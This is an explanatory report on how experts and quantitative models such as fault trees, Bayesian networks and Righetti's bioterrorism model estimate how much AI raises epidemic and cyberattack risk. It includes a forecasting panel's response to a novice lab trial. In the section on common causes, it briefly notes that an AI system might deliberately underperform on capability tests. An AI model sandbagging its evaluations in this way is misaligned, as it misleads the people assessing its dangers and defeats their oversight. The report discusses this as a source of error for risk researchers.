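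The institute also asked the 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately had a median of 0.18%. Their answers also varied widely, so accurately predicting how beginners would perform evidently did not lead them to agree on how dangerous beginners would be.

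Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate and then learned that it had made no measurable difference. A small change could still be reasonable, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, the outbreak question was about 2028, and the forecasters knew that the trial provided little evidence about obtaining materials or deciding to attack. They made larger changes to their estimates of whether beginners could make a virus than to their estimates of an outbreak.

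### Why fivefold uplift only doubles the risk

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. In one scenario, 25% of participants with AI succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. This fivefold difference only slightly more than doubled the median forecast of an outbreak, from the usual 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

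The answers follow a simple pattern, however. Let *s* be the percentage of novices who succeed with AI. Then the forecasts are close to a straight line:

annual risk of an outbreak ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × *s*

For *s* = 5% the line gives 0.3%, and for *s* = 25% it gives 0.7%, both matching the forecasters' answers. For *s* = 50% it gives 1.2%, slightly below their 1.3%. The constant 0.2% is the risk that would remain if no novice succeeded. The panel's medians are therefore consistent with the view that about two-thirds of the present risk is unrelated to novices, and that only the remaining third grows as novices become more capable. When *s* rises from 5% to 25%, that third grows fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the total risk becomes about 2.3 times what it was.

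The other two-thirds might come partly from accidental releases, which the institute counted as human-caused. An accident in a professional laboratory does not depend on what a chatbot can teach a beginner. States and trained biologists also need less help from AI than beginners do. A beginner who can do the trial's tasks would still have to want to cause an epidemic, get the materials and release a pathogen that spreads, and the forecasters may have thought that many of the newly capable people would not do all three. A calculation restricted to lone attackers leaves out most of the risk that AI does not affect. This is partly why the bioterrorism model described earlier shows a much steeper rise in annual risk, from 0.15% to 1.0%.

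The line is a description of group medians, and no single forecaster need believe it.

### Why the later forecast was 0.3% and not 1.5%

AI had passed the virology test by the time the institute questioned the second panel, but the panel forecast 0.3%, compared with 1.5% from the experts in the first study.

| | Survey published in July 2025 | Survey linked to the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters |
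| Harm in question | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Had AI passed the virology test? | Not yet | Yes |
| Overall forecast for 2028 | 0.3% | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial |
| Forecast if AI passes the virology test | 1.5% | (already passed) |
| Forecast if half of novices succeed | 1.25% (at making influenza virus) | 1.3% (at the trial's core tasks) |

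The figures for the first survey are the experts' medians, and those for the second cover the whole panel.

The difference in the harm threshold cannot explain the gap. An outbreak counted in the second survey if it killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, and adding the damage criterion can only raise the probability. The second question also explicitly included accidents, which should have raised the second panel's estimate further if the experts in the first survey were thinking mainly of attacks.

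The second panel may have consisted of more sceptical people, but chance alone is not a plausible explanation. At least three-quarters of its members gave 1% or less. The probability of that would be well under one in 10,000 if they had been drawn at random from a population in which half the people would say 1.5% or more. But the institute did not draw either panel at random, and it may have recruited different sorts of people. Nobody asked the second panel for a forecast at the beginning of 2025, so it is even possible that its forecast would have been 0.06% then and had risen fivefold by the time it was surveyed.

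Still, the gap probably comes from different views of how much practical ability a high test score represents, rather than different views of epidemics in general. The two panels gave the same overall forecast, and they also nearly agreed on the risk in a world where half of all beginners succeed, at 1.25% and 1.3% (last row of the table).

On the second panel's line, a risk of 1.5% corresponds to about 65% of beginners succeeding with AI. The second panel expected much less from the models of mid-2025, which had already passed the test. Its median prediction for the trial was 27%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The first panel thus seems to have assumed that passing the test implied far more practical ability than it did. The date in the question may explain part of the difference, because the first panel could assume two more years of progress after AI passed.

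This does not fully explain the gap. On the same line, a forecaster who expected 27% of novices to succeed should have put the risk at about 0.7%, but the second panel gave 0.3% before it had seen any results. The disappointing trial therefore cannot be why its forecast was low to begin with. Comparing medians is rough, because the person with the median view of the trial may not have the median view of outbreaks. But the discrepancy is in the direction one would expect if people give large answers when asked to imagine a change, then do not carry those answers over into their ordinary forecasts. The survey published in July 2025 asked about thirteen such changes, which encouraged participants to find differences between them.

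Another possible explanation is that the second panel assumed the safeguards in the first study would be in place by 2028. Its 0.3% forecast is close to the 0.4% that the first study's experts predicted with those safeguards. But assuming this in late 2025 would have required a lot of confidence in governments, since the law did not yet require screening and capable models were free to download.

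Finally, some members of the second panel may not have known that AI had passed the test, in which case their forecasts are weak evidence of how people respond to the news. The clearest check would be to question the original 46 experts again, which the institute told TIME in July 2025 it planned to do. If they now answered 0.3%, the institute could ask each of them whether they had changed their mind about the test or had never really meant the 1.5%.

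Until then, the second panel's 0.2% to 0.3% is the best available figure for what experts now believe the annual risk to be, and it would be wrong to quote the 1.5% instead. The unchanged 0.3% doesn't show that AI adds no risk, because neither panel estimated the risk without AI.

### Newer models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Evidence about their successors comes mostly from testing the models alone, without human beginners. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the tests in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support. In another, it completes as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it can on its own. A good result on the second test would be relevant to a future with automated laboratories, but the test does not measure how much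 the model helps a person doing lab work.

Test scores have also become less useful as conditions for a forecast. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many of the tasks in such tests no longer distinguish new models from older ones. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers believe are more relevant to real dangers. AI has already passed the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test can no longer serve as a condition. A new survey would need a harder test or, better, a condition based on what people achieve with AI's help.

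A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, bases its conditions on how fast AI as a whole progresses rather than on test results. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. These forecasts cover AI-related catastrophes of any kind, not just epidemics, and the threshold is thousands of times higher than 100,000 deaths. The fivefold difference here is between two imagined futures, while the one in the epidemic study is between an imagined future and the experts' overall forecast.

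For epidemics, the most informative new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models. METR puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology tests cost to develop, but it also took four people more than a year. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A repeat would have to be faster for its results to apply to models that people still use.

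The second panel did not expect much to change. After seeing the results, it gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range given how far off most of the same forecasters had been about the first trial. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure was due to bad advice that newer models no longer give. If 25% succeeded in a repeat instead, the panel's answers imply an annual risk of about 0.7%.

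## Building an estimate from parts with fault trees and related models

An analyst can estimate the risk of an epidemic by splitting the path to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. This shows which steps make an epidemic unlikely, which a forecaster who gives a single figure, such as 0.3% a year, need not do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Catastrophic reactor accidents were too rare to count, so the study's analysts broke them down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and worked out how likely the failures were to combine.

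The aerospace and chemical industries later refined the method, and other researchers have drawn similar diagrams of accidental nuclear war. Regulators can set limits in the same terms. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

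### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory studies a dangerous virus, and the disaster is an outbreak in the nearby town. The virus escapes if a worker catches it (a 2% chance each year) or if the waste treatment fails (1%). Health officials then try to contain it and fail 25% of the time.

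The two ways out meet at an OR gate, where any one input is enough. The chance that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02%, so the chance of an escape is 2.98%. An escape and a failure of containment then meet at an AND gate, where every input has to happen. Multiplying 2.98% by 25% gives an annual risk of about 0.75%. For inputs with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formulas are:

OR gate: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

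AND gate: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The OR formula is correct if the inputs are independent. The AND formula also works for dependent inputs if each probability after the first is the chance of that input occurring given that all the earlier ones have occurred.

A fault tree also helps an analyst compare remedies. In the example, every combination that leads to an outbreak includes a containment failure, so halving the rate of those failures would halve the risk. Perfect waste treatment would cut the risk by only a third.

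An event tree runs the other way, from one starting event to all its possible outcomes. Here the starting event is a worker's infection. Officials contain the infection 75% of the time. When they fail, suppose the virus dies out by chance in 60% of cases and spreads in the other 40%. The overall probabilities are then 75% for containment, 15% for dying out by chance and 10% for an outbreak. Since the chance of an infected worker is 2% a year, the annual risk of an outbreak by this route is 0.2%.

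A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. These tables grow quickly, from eight probabilities for an item with three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for one with ten. The analyst can let one cause affect several items, and can update the whole network after learning that one of them has happened. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the network needs extensions to represent a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

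For deliberate attacks, analysts usually put the tree inside a larger product:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

AI may lead more people to attempt an attack because they think they will succeed. It may also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. These effects multiply, so if AI raised the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage by half each, the expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large.

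### A model of lone attackers

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, applies this kind of product to epidemics. It covers attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

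Righetti multiplies six numbers. The first four are how many people could afford to try, what share of them could make a virus as complex as influenza, what share of those could do everything else without being stopped, and how many of the remaining people would attempt it in a given year. The fifth is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%. The sixth is the number of deaths if it does, which averages 2.5 million.

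The first four vary widely between groups of people. In the table, an arrow separates the value without AI from the value with it. The bottom row is the product of the central estimates, including the 20%.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
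| Share of those who could do the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The bottom row adds up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, differ slightly because they are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times.

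Without AI, about three-quarters of the risk comes from trained biologists, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model. With AI, 60% of the risk comes from science graduates. Trained biologists can often succeed already, so even doubling their success rate adds only 0.12 percentage points. Science graduates are far more numerous, and hardly any of them can succeed today.

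The 1% for science graduates depends on how soon people give up. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would therefore last three months and 8% a year. The median survey respondent thought a science graduate had a 0.8% chance of making the virus in three months and a 7% chance in a year, so most of the expected successes come from the few who persist for a year or more. To raise the overall rate to 11%, AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most quit.

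Righetti's scenario also assumes that AI can help draw up an attack plan that a panel of judges would call satisfactory, yet Righetti deliberately keeps the share who could do the rest at 26%. Someone who makes a virus without help is probably unusually able, and so likely to manage the other tasks too. Once AI helps more ordinary people through the laboratory stage, the average person who gets that far is less able. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this out.

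That 26% is uncertain. Righetti's summary table gives 33%, mislabeled as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the final figure in the text is 50%. With 50%, the central estimates give an annual risk of 0.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, so this discrepancy nearly doubles the risk in the AI scenario.

### How many people would try

The weakest input is the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic. For science graduates, Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million people per year, a hundredfold spread. The evidence is mostly analogy. About two people with science degrees in the past 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which suggests a rate of 0.01. Known plots to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1. Some survey answers implied 100, but Righetti thinks those respondents may have misread the question.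 Public records also leave out plots that police stopped quietly or plotters abandoned.

If all these rates were ten times too high, the risk with and without AI would be a tenth of the estimate. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The relative risk is therefore much more reliable than the risk difference. AI could make a large difference even though Righetti's 90% ranges overlap (0.02% to 1.4% without AI, 0.15% to 13% with it), because much of the uncertainty is about inputs that the two scenarios share.

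The relative risk does depend on another assumption about willingness. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates and other people in the AI scenario, reasoning that more people will try something if they expect it to work. That is plausible, but no direct evidence supports the size of the effect. Without the doubling, the risk with AI is 0.69% instead of 1.14%. Nearly half of the risk that AI adds in this model comes from a guess about motives, which tests of an AI system's knowledge of biology could not confirm.

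Righetti shows how strongly ability and willingness interact. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves annual deaths below 10,000, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both results in more than 100,000 deaths a year.

### From probabilities to deaths

The model's main result is that AI adds an average of about 12,000 deaths a year, raising the total from 2,000 to 14,000. In most years nobody would die, but very occasionally millions would.

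The 2,000 and 14,000 are also medians of the simulated results, whereas an expected number of deaths is normally a mean. Simulation runs with very high death tolls pull the mean far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of several uncertain numbers often do, Righetti's 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies a mean about four times the median. The 12,000 may therefore be much too low even if every input is right.

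In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, and annual deaths reach about 50,000. An analyst who looked only at that probability would miss most of this effect.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and then gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of annual risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read Righetti's figures before giving their own. The reviewers also disagreed with each other so much that for some inputs their 90% ranges did not overlap.

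### SaferAI's method and its cyber models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a more general method in December 2025. Murray and colleagues first choose specific scenarios, break each into parts and estimate every part for attackers who use little or no AI. For each part, they then pick a relevant test of AI ability and ask experts how much an AI system with a given score would change the estimate for that part. They combine the answers in a Bayesian network.

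The experts are told the hardest task that an AI system can do, and they estimate how likely an attacker with that system is to complete a particular step. Asking about five or so tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links test scores to risk. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can read a new estimate off the curve without questioning the experts again. Righetti's model, by contrast, has two AI scenarios, each of which a system either reaches or does not.

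The method has a third kind of gate, for an attacker who can use only one of several approaches because trying one would reveal the others. If two approaches would work 30% and 20% of the time, an OR gate gives a 44% chance of success, but an attacker who has to choose one has at most a 30% chance.

The fullest published application is to computer crime, which leaves far more data than bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets, and measures harm in dollars. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The steps within an attempt come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' actions, such as gaining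 access to a network and then moving through it.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated harm. AI that could reliably do every task in the two chosen tests raised it significantly further. The top scores on those tests were then 55% and 12.5%, but AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the higher estimates probably reflect the present better. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped amateurs more than skilled attackers, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase in estimated harm.

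Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for only one of the scenarios behind these results, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower.

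These gaps compound because each model multiplies three quantities. If all three were 70% lower, the product would be 37 times lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts may be the ones who are wrong, but the disagreement is too large for anyone to rely on the dollar figures. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

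Some evidence suggests that expert review catches bad inputs. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of a model's twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But this was a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and nobody could run an equally convincing check on an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic.

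### When one cause defeats several safeguards

A common cause is one event that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers have an AI system that is good at deception, and that each safeguard relies on spotting lies. With the AI system, each safeguard fails 40% of the time, and without it, 2.5%. Each still fails 10% of the time overall:

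0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%

If the safeguards are independent once we know whether attackers have the system, the chance that both fail is:

0.2 × (40%)² + 0.8 × (2.5%)² = 3.25%

The true risk is 3.25%, more than three times the estimate we would get by treating the safeguards' failures as independent. Checking each safeguard separately would still show the expected 10% failure rate. Almost all of the risk comes from cases in which attackers have the AI system.

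The common cause also makes adding safeguards less helpful. A third safeguard with the same failure rates would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% if all three were independent, but only from 3.25% to 1.28% with the common cause. A safeguard that does not depend on spotting lies, such as a stockpile of protective equipment, would help more than another one that does.

A Bayesian network can represent all this by giving both safeguards' failures a shared cause. It can also update its probabilities after one safeguard fails. In that case, the probability that attackers have the AI system rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that the other safeguard fails rises from 10% to 32.5%. A plain fault tree that treats the safeguards as independent would leave the other safeguard's chance of failure at 10%.

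The same dependence lowers the risk at an OR gate. If either failure were enough to let an attacker through, the risk would be 19% with independent safeguards and 16.75% with the common cause. Ignoring common causes can therefore make a risk look too large as well as too small.

General-purpose AI makes common causes more likely because the same system can help with many steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. Estimating these connections is laborious because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current risk models assume the inputs are independent. SaferAI's cyber models partly avoid this assumption by making the probability of each step depend on an AI system's test score, so a more capable system raises the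 chances of many steps at once.

The tests can be a common cause of error. If developers do not try hard enough to bring out everything a system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, its scores will be too low and every model that uses them will underestimate the risk. Running more models on the same scores would not reveal the problem. Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty about whether tests understate AI's abilities to outweigh uncertainty about any other input in a full network.

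### Do long chains underestimate risk?

Critics of these models object that multiplying many probabilities below 1 will make almost anything look unlikely. They also point out that analysts list the routes they can think of, and attackers may find others.

Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall chance of 35%. If the true figure for each step is 95%, the overall chance is 60%. Slightly underestimating an attacker's chances at every step therefore makes the overall estimate much too low, and slight overestimates have the opposite effect.

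A more systematic error comes from treating steps as independent when the same person performs them all. Righetti supposes that making influenza virus takes 14 difficult steps and that people get each one wrong 3% of the time, an error rate borrowed from surgery. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting through without a mistake would be 65%. But a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, and so is more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh. The same applies to laboratory steps, so the true chance is higher than 65%.

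The error can be much larger for attackers, who vary more in skill than surgeons do. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 5% of the time. The average chance of passing any one step is 12.5%, and multiplying the three averages together gives an estimated success rate of 0.2%. The actual rate is 5.1%, about 26 times as high, and nearly all of those who succeed are skilled.

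The error comes from using the average for everyone who starts as the estimate for the later steps, not from multiplying. Of the people who pass the first step, 53% pass the second, and of those, 77% pass the third. Multiplying 12.5%, 53% and 77% gives the correct 5.1%. SaferAI's cyber models use probabilities in this form, with each step conditional on success in the one before. Righetti made a rougher correction for the same reason, by raising the estimate for the tasks outside the laboratory.

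It is less certain whether experts can answer such questions well. Few people have a considered opinion about what share of attackers skilled enough to pass one obstacle would also pass the next. The correction depends on how much attackers vary, and there is very little data on that for rare attacks.

Missing routes are harder to fix. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the analyst considers one method for each, which works half the time. The overall chance of success is then 12.5%. If each step also has a second method that works half the time, and attackers can try both, the chance of passing each step rises to 75% and the overall chance to 42%. Engineers can allow for missing routes by adding a "leak", the probability that something not in the diagram produces the result. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not listed every route, but set the leak to zero for simplicity.

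A broad question, such as how likely an attacker is to get into a computer network by any means, lets experts allow for methods that nobody has listed. Asking about one method at a time prevents this, and if each expert imagines a different method, the combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. But narrow questions are easier to answer, show which defences matter most and correspond better to tests of AI ability. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes.

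A model can also leave out whole scenarios. In cybersecurity, SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods produce 560 combinations, and it chose nine scenarios to model. Many of the 560 are unrealistic or nearly identical, so the nine may cover much more than 9/560 of the danger. But the selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, and some experts expect AI to enable new kinds of attack. One example in the methodology paper is an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with a worm that itself uses AI.

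Experts at the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods may for this reason produce lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high to accept, but not that it is low enough. The missing routes are a good reason to call these estimates lower bounds, but other modelling choices push the estimates up. Righetti's AI scenarios leave out any new safeguards. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, and neither approach includes defenders who adapt as attacks increase.

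The complaint about missing routes is therefore strongest when someone presents one of these figures as the total risk from AI, and much weaker when an analyst uses a model to find which step matters most in a particular kind of attack. The complaint about long chains is valid for models that multiply averages. Asking experts conditional questions resolves it in principle, if they can supply the numbers.

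### What modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given AI risk, and if two teams choose different structures, their results are hard to compare. Analysts also can't list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as reactor engineers could for a plant, because people keep finding new uses for such systems.

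Most models describe a single moment, with fixed attackers and defences. Real attacks can last for weeks, and each side changes its methods as it learns about the other. Modellers could add time and feedback to the diagrams, but every addition needs more inputs that nobody knows well. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since it can make a result look more accurate than it is. The alternative is to keep the models simple and revise them whenever the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system. That takes money and staff, and participants worried that the field has too little of both.

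The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure. SaferAI's estimates for attackers without AI rely mostly on data from before criminals had widely adopted it. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, fewer attacks will happen without it, and incident reports often do not record whether an attacker used it. Researchers may eventually need experiments to measure what people can do without AI.

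Nobody can check the final results against a record of catastrophes, and the absence of catastrophes is weak evidence. Righetti's model puts the chance of a lone attack with an engineered virus at about 1% a year without AI, whether or not the attack leads to an epidemic. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such attack in 30 years would be 74%. At 8% a year, the upper end of the 90% range, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be only 8%. A history without attacks therefore counts against the highest estimates but cannot show whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%.

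Parts of a model are easier to check than the whole. Jackson and colleagues recommend using randomised trials to test individual inputs, and Active Site's laboratory trial comes close to testing one of Righetti's. Both of Righetti's AI scenarios require an extra 10% of science graduates to succeed at making influenza virus within three months. The trial found no sign that the AI systems of mid-2025 had met that requirement, even though it used a simpler virus, but it was small and lasted only eight weeks. A similar trial could show whether current systems meet the requirement, but not how many people would try.

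Another proposal is to build several models with different structures and compare their results, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage and still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most, which may be all a government needs to know. But similar results are reassuring only if the models have different sources of error. If ten models all estimate willingness from the same few historical cases, their results could match closely and still all be wrong.

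## How experts are questioned and how far their numbers can be trusted

Surveys of epidemic risk and step-by-step models of attacks both depend on somebody's judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources that quantify the risk of extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related catastrophes. They found that 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

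Using a model doesn't guarantee a better number. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, yet one was more than ten million times the other.

### Surveys, Delphi rounds, test questions and tournaments

In a one-off survey, people answer separately and the researchers usually report the median. If the answers are independent, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes shared by a whole profession remain. The answers may not be independent, because people often fill in these surveys at conferences, where they may already have discussed the questions.

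RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it, and lets everyone revise. This continues for two or more rounds. Experts learn from each other this way, but some may give up a good minority view for the sake of agreement. A newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) drops the aim of consensus. Experts argue openly and then submit their final estimates anonymously.

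The interviewer's technique also affects the answers. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They doubted that this could happen, and a written survey might have recorded many estimates of zero. Manheim instead challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, the experts gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well. Only one still ruled it out, arguing that public-health authorities would always stop the disease in time.

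Roger Cooke's method gives the most weight to the experts who come closest on test questions whose answers the researchers know or can easily find out. Suppose two experts put an annual risk at 0.1% and 2%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 1.05%. If the first expert did much better on the test and gets 90% of the weight, the estimate falls to 0.29%. Several studies have found this method more accurate than simple averaging. But nobody can write test questions about unprecedented catastrophes, so researchers have to assume that people who judge ordinary events well also judge extreme ones well. That assumption is doubtful, since the forecasters who best predicted Active Site's laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

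A forecasting tournament adds prizes and debate. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions. Participants first forecast privately, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their answers over four stages. They also voted on which of their teammates' comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners.

The debate changed few minds. AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gave these figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. In some unproductive exchanges,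 an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. Some participants had more mundane explanations. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who often took more than a week to give feedback.

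Who took part also affected the results. According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore come from an unusual group and may not reflect what most specialists think.

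Beard and colleagues rated each method informally on four criteria:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by test questions or track record | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
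| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

They concluded that no method is best for every purpose, but that researchers should use Delphi and similar procedures much more. They especially criticised the unstructured surveys behind most estimates of AI risk. The tournament, held after they wrote this in 2020, met part of the criticism by making participants explain their forecasts and respond to each other. Weighted judgement got a low rating because suitable test questions about extinction are lacking. The method may work better for smaller harms, such as computer crime, where the answers to many questions are already known.

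### Combining the answers

Researchers have to combine a set of forecasts into one figure, and for rare events the choice of method can matter more than any individual forecast. Suppose five people put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, 0.05%. The mean is 2.04%, about 40 times as high, almost entirely because of the 10% forecast.

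The geometric mean of odds is a compromise between the two. Each probability *p* becomes odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

combined odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄ × *o*₅)^(1/5)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

Here the answer is 0.10%. The three methods react differently when one forecaster becomes more extreme:

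| | Original five forecasts | Highest is 50% instead of 10% | Lowest is one in a trillion instead of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mean | 2.04% | 10.04% | 2.03% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.003% |

The mean is sensitive to very high answers and the geometric mean to very low ones. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers. Several superforecasters in the tournament answered zero to questions about extinction, so an analyst would have to drop or replace those answers before using the geometric mean.

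The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right. There is then a one in five chance that the risk is 10%, which alone adds 2 percentage points to the mean. The median makes more sense if the 10% is probably a mistake. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that simple averaging is enough if forecasters have much the same information and differ because of random error. If forecasters know different things, they write, averaging loses some of what they know, and a better method also considers how far each person has moved from the base rate.

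Most published estimates of AI's effect on epidemics are medians, so a small group of very worried experts hardly affects them. In the survey linked to the laboratory trial, the median forecast probability of an outbreak was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 1% or more, so the mean could be several times the median.

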